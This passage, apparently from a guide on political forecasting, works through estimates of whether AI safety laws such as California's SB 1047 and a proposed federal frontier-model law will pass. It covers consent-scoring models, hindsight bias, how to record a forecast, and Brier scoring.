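Anyone who scores SB 1047 now knows that Newsom vetoed it, which makes it easy to give him 0.45. In August 2024 the same person might have given him 0.6, and the forecast would have been 0.51, about an even chance of the bill becoming law. The case therefore shows a flaw in adding up weights, which fails even when the governor is certain to refuse, but it does not show that multiplying consents would have predicted the veto. Using only documents written before the decision helps a little, but scorers will still be tempted to pay most attention to the ones that turned out to matter.

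The federal figures also look more exact than they are. If the three consents were 0.35, 0.1 and 0.2, the first estimate would be 0.007. If they were 0.65, 0.35 and 0.45, it would be 0.10. Informed people could defend either set, so the most we can conclude is that the law is unlikely, with a chance of roughly 1 to 10 per cent in ordinary conditions and rather more after a serious accident. As a precaution, several people can score the actors separately before discussing them, then look at where they disagree most.

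The 1971 course notes acknowledged that PRINCE had "no more, but possibly no less, validity than a book", and its users had no proof that its theories were correct. Some later models use more elaborate arithmetic. In *Multidimensional Bargaining Using KTAB* (2015), for example, the probability that one option beats another depends on how much support each has. That is more realistic than declaring the option with more support the winner, but someone still has to judge the support. The main benefit of scoring may be that people disagree about something specific, such as whether Trump should be scored 0.3 or 0.1, rather than about whether the bill "has momentum".

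### Recording and scoring forecasts

The best protection against hindsight is to write the forecast down before the result is known. An entry for the federal law might read:

- **Date of forecast:** 5 December 2026.
- **Question:** Will a federal law enacted by 31 December 2027 require independent assessment of frontier models before release and let a regulator block a release?
- **Counts as yes:** Both duties are in the enacted text, even if they take effect later.
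- **Forecast:** 0.06.
- **Would raise it:** A Republican senator co-sponsors a strict bill, or a committee approves one by the summer.
- **Would lower it:** Party leaders agree on a bill that requires only disclosure, or Trump threatens a veto.

When the forecaster changes the number, the old entry should stay in the record with its date.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far a set of forecasts was from what happened. If f is the forecast and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then over N forecasts:

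**Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²**

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. SB 1047 did not become law, so o = 0. The PRINCE share, read as a probability, would have scored (0.64 − 0)² = 0.41, which is worse than always answering 0.5. The 0.38 from the three consents would have scored (0.38 − 0)² = 0.14. Neither score counts as a real forecasting result, because nobody recorded these forecasts in August 2024.

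Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the chance they believe. Someone who believes the true chance is p and reports f expects a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f = p.

One forecast is weak evidence of how well a method works. If the federal law fails, a forecast of 0.06 will score an excellent 0.0036 and a forecast of 0.01 an excellent 0.0001. If it passes, they will score a terrible 0.88 and 0.98. The forecaster therefore needs more questions, preferably some that resolve sooner and are less one-sided, such as whether a Republican senator will co-sponsor one of the strict bills by 31 March 2027, whether a committee in either chamber will approve one by 30 June, and whether the House will pass one by 30 September. These events are related, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. But by the autumn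 they would start to show whether the forecaster has been too hopeful about Congress, while there is still time to revise the forecast for December.
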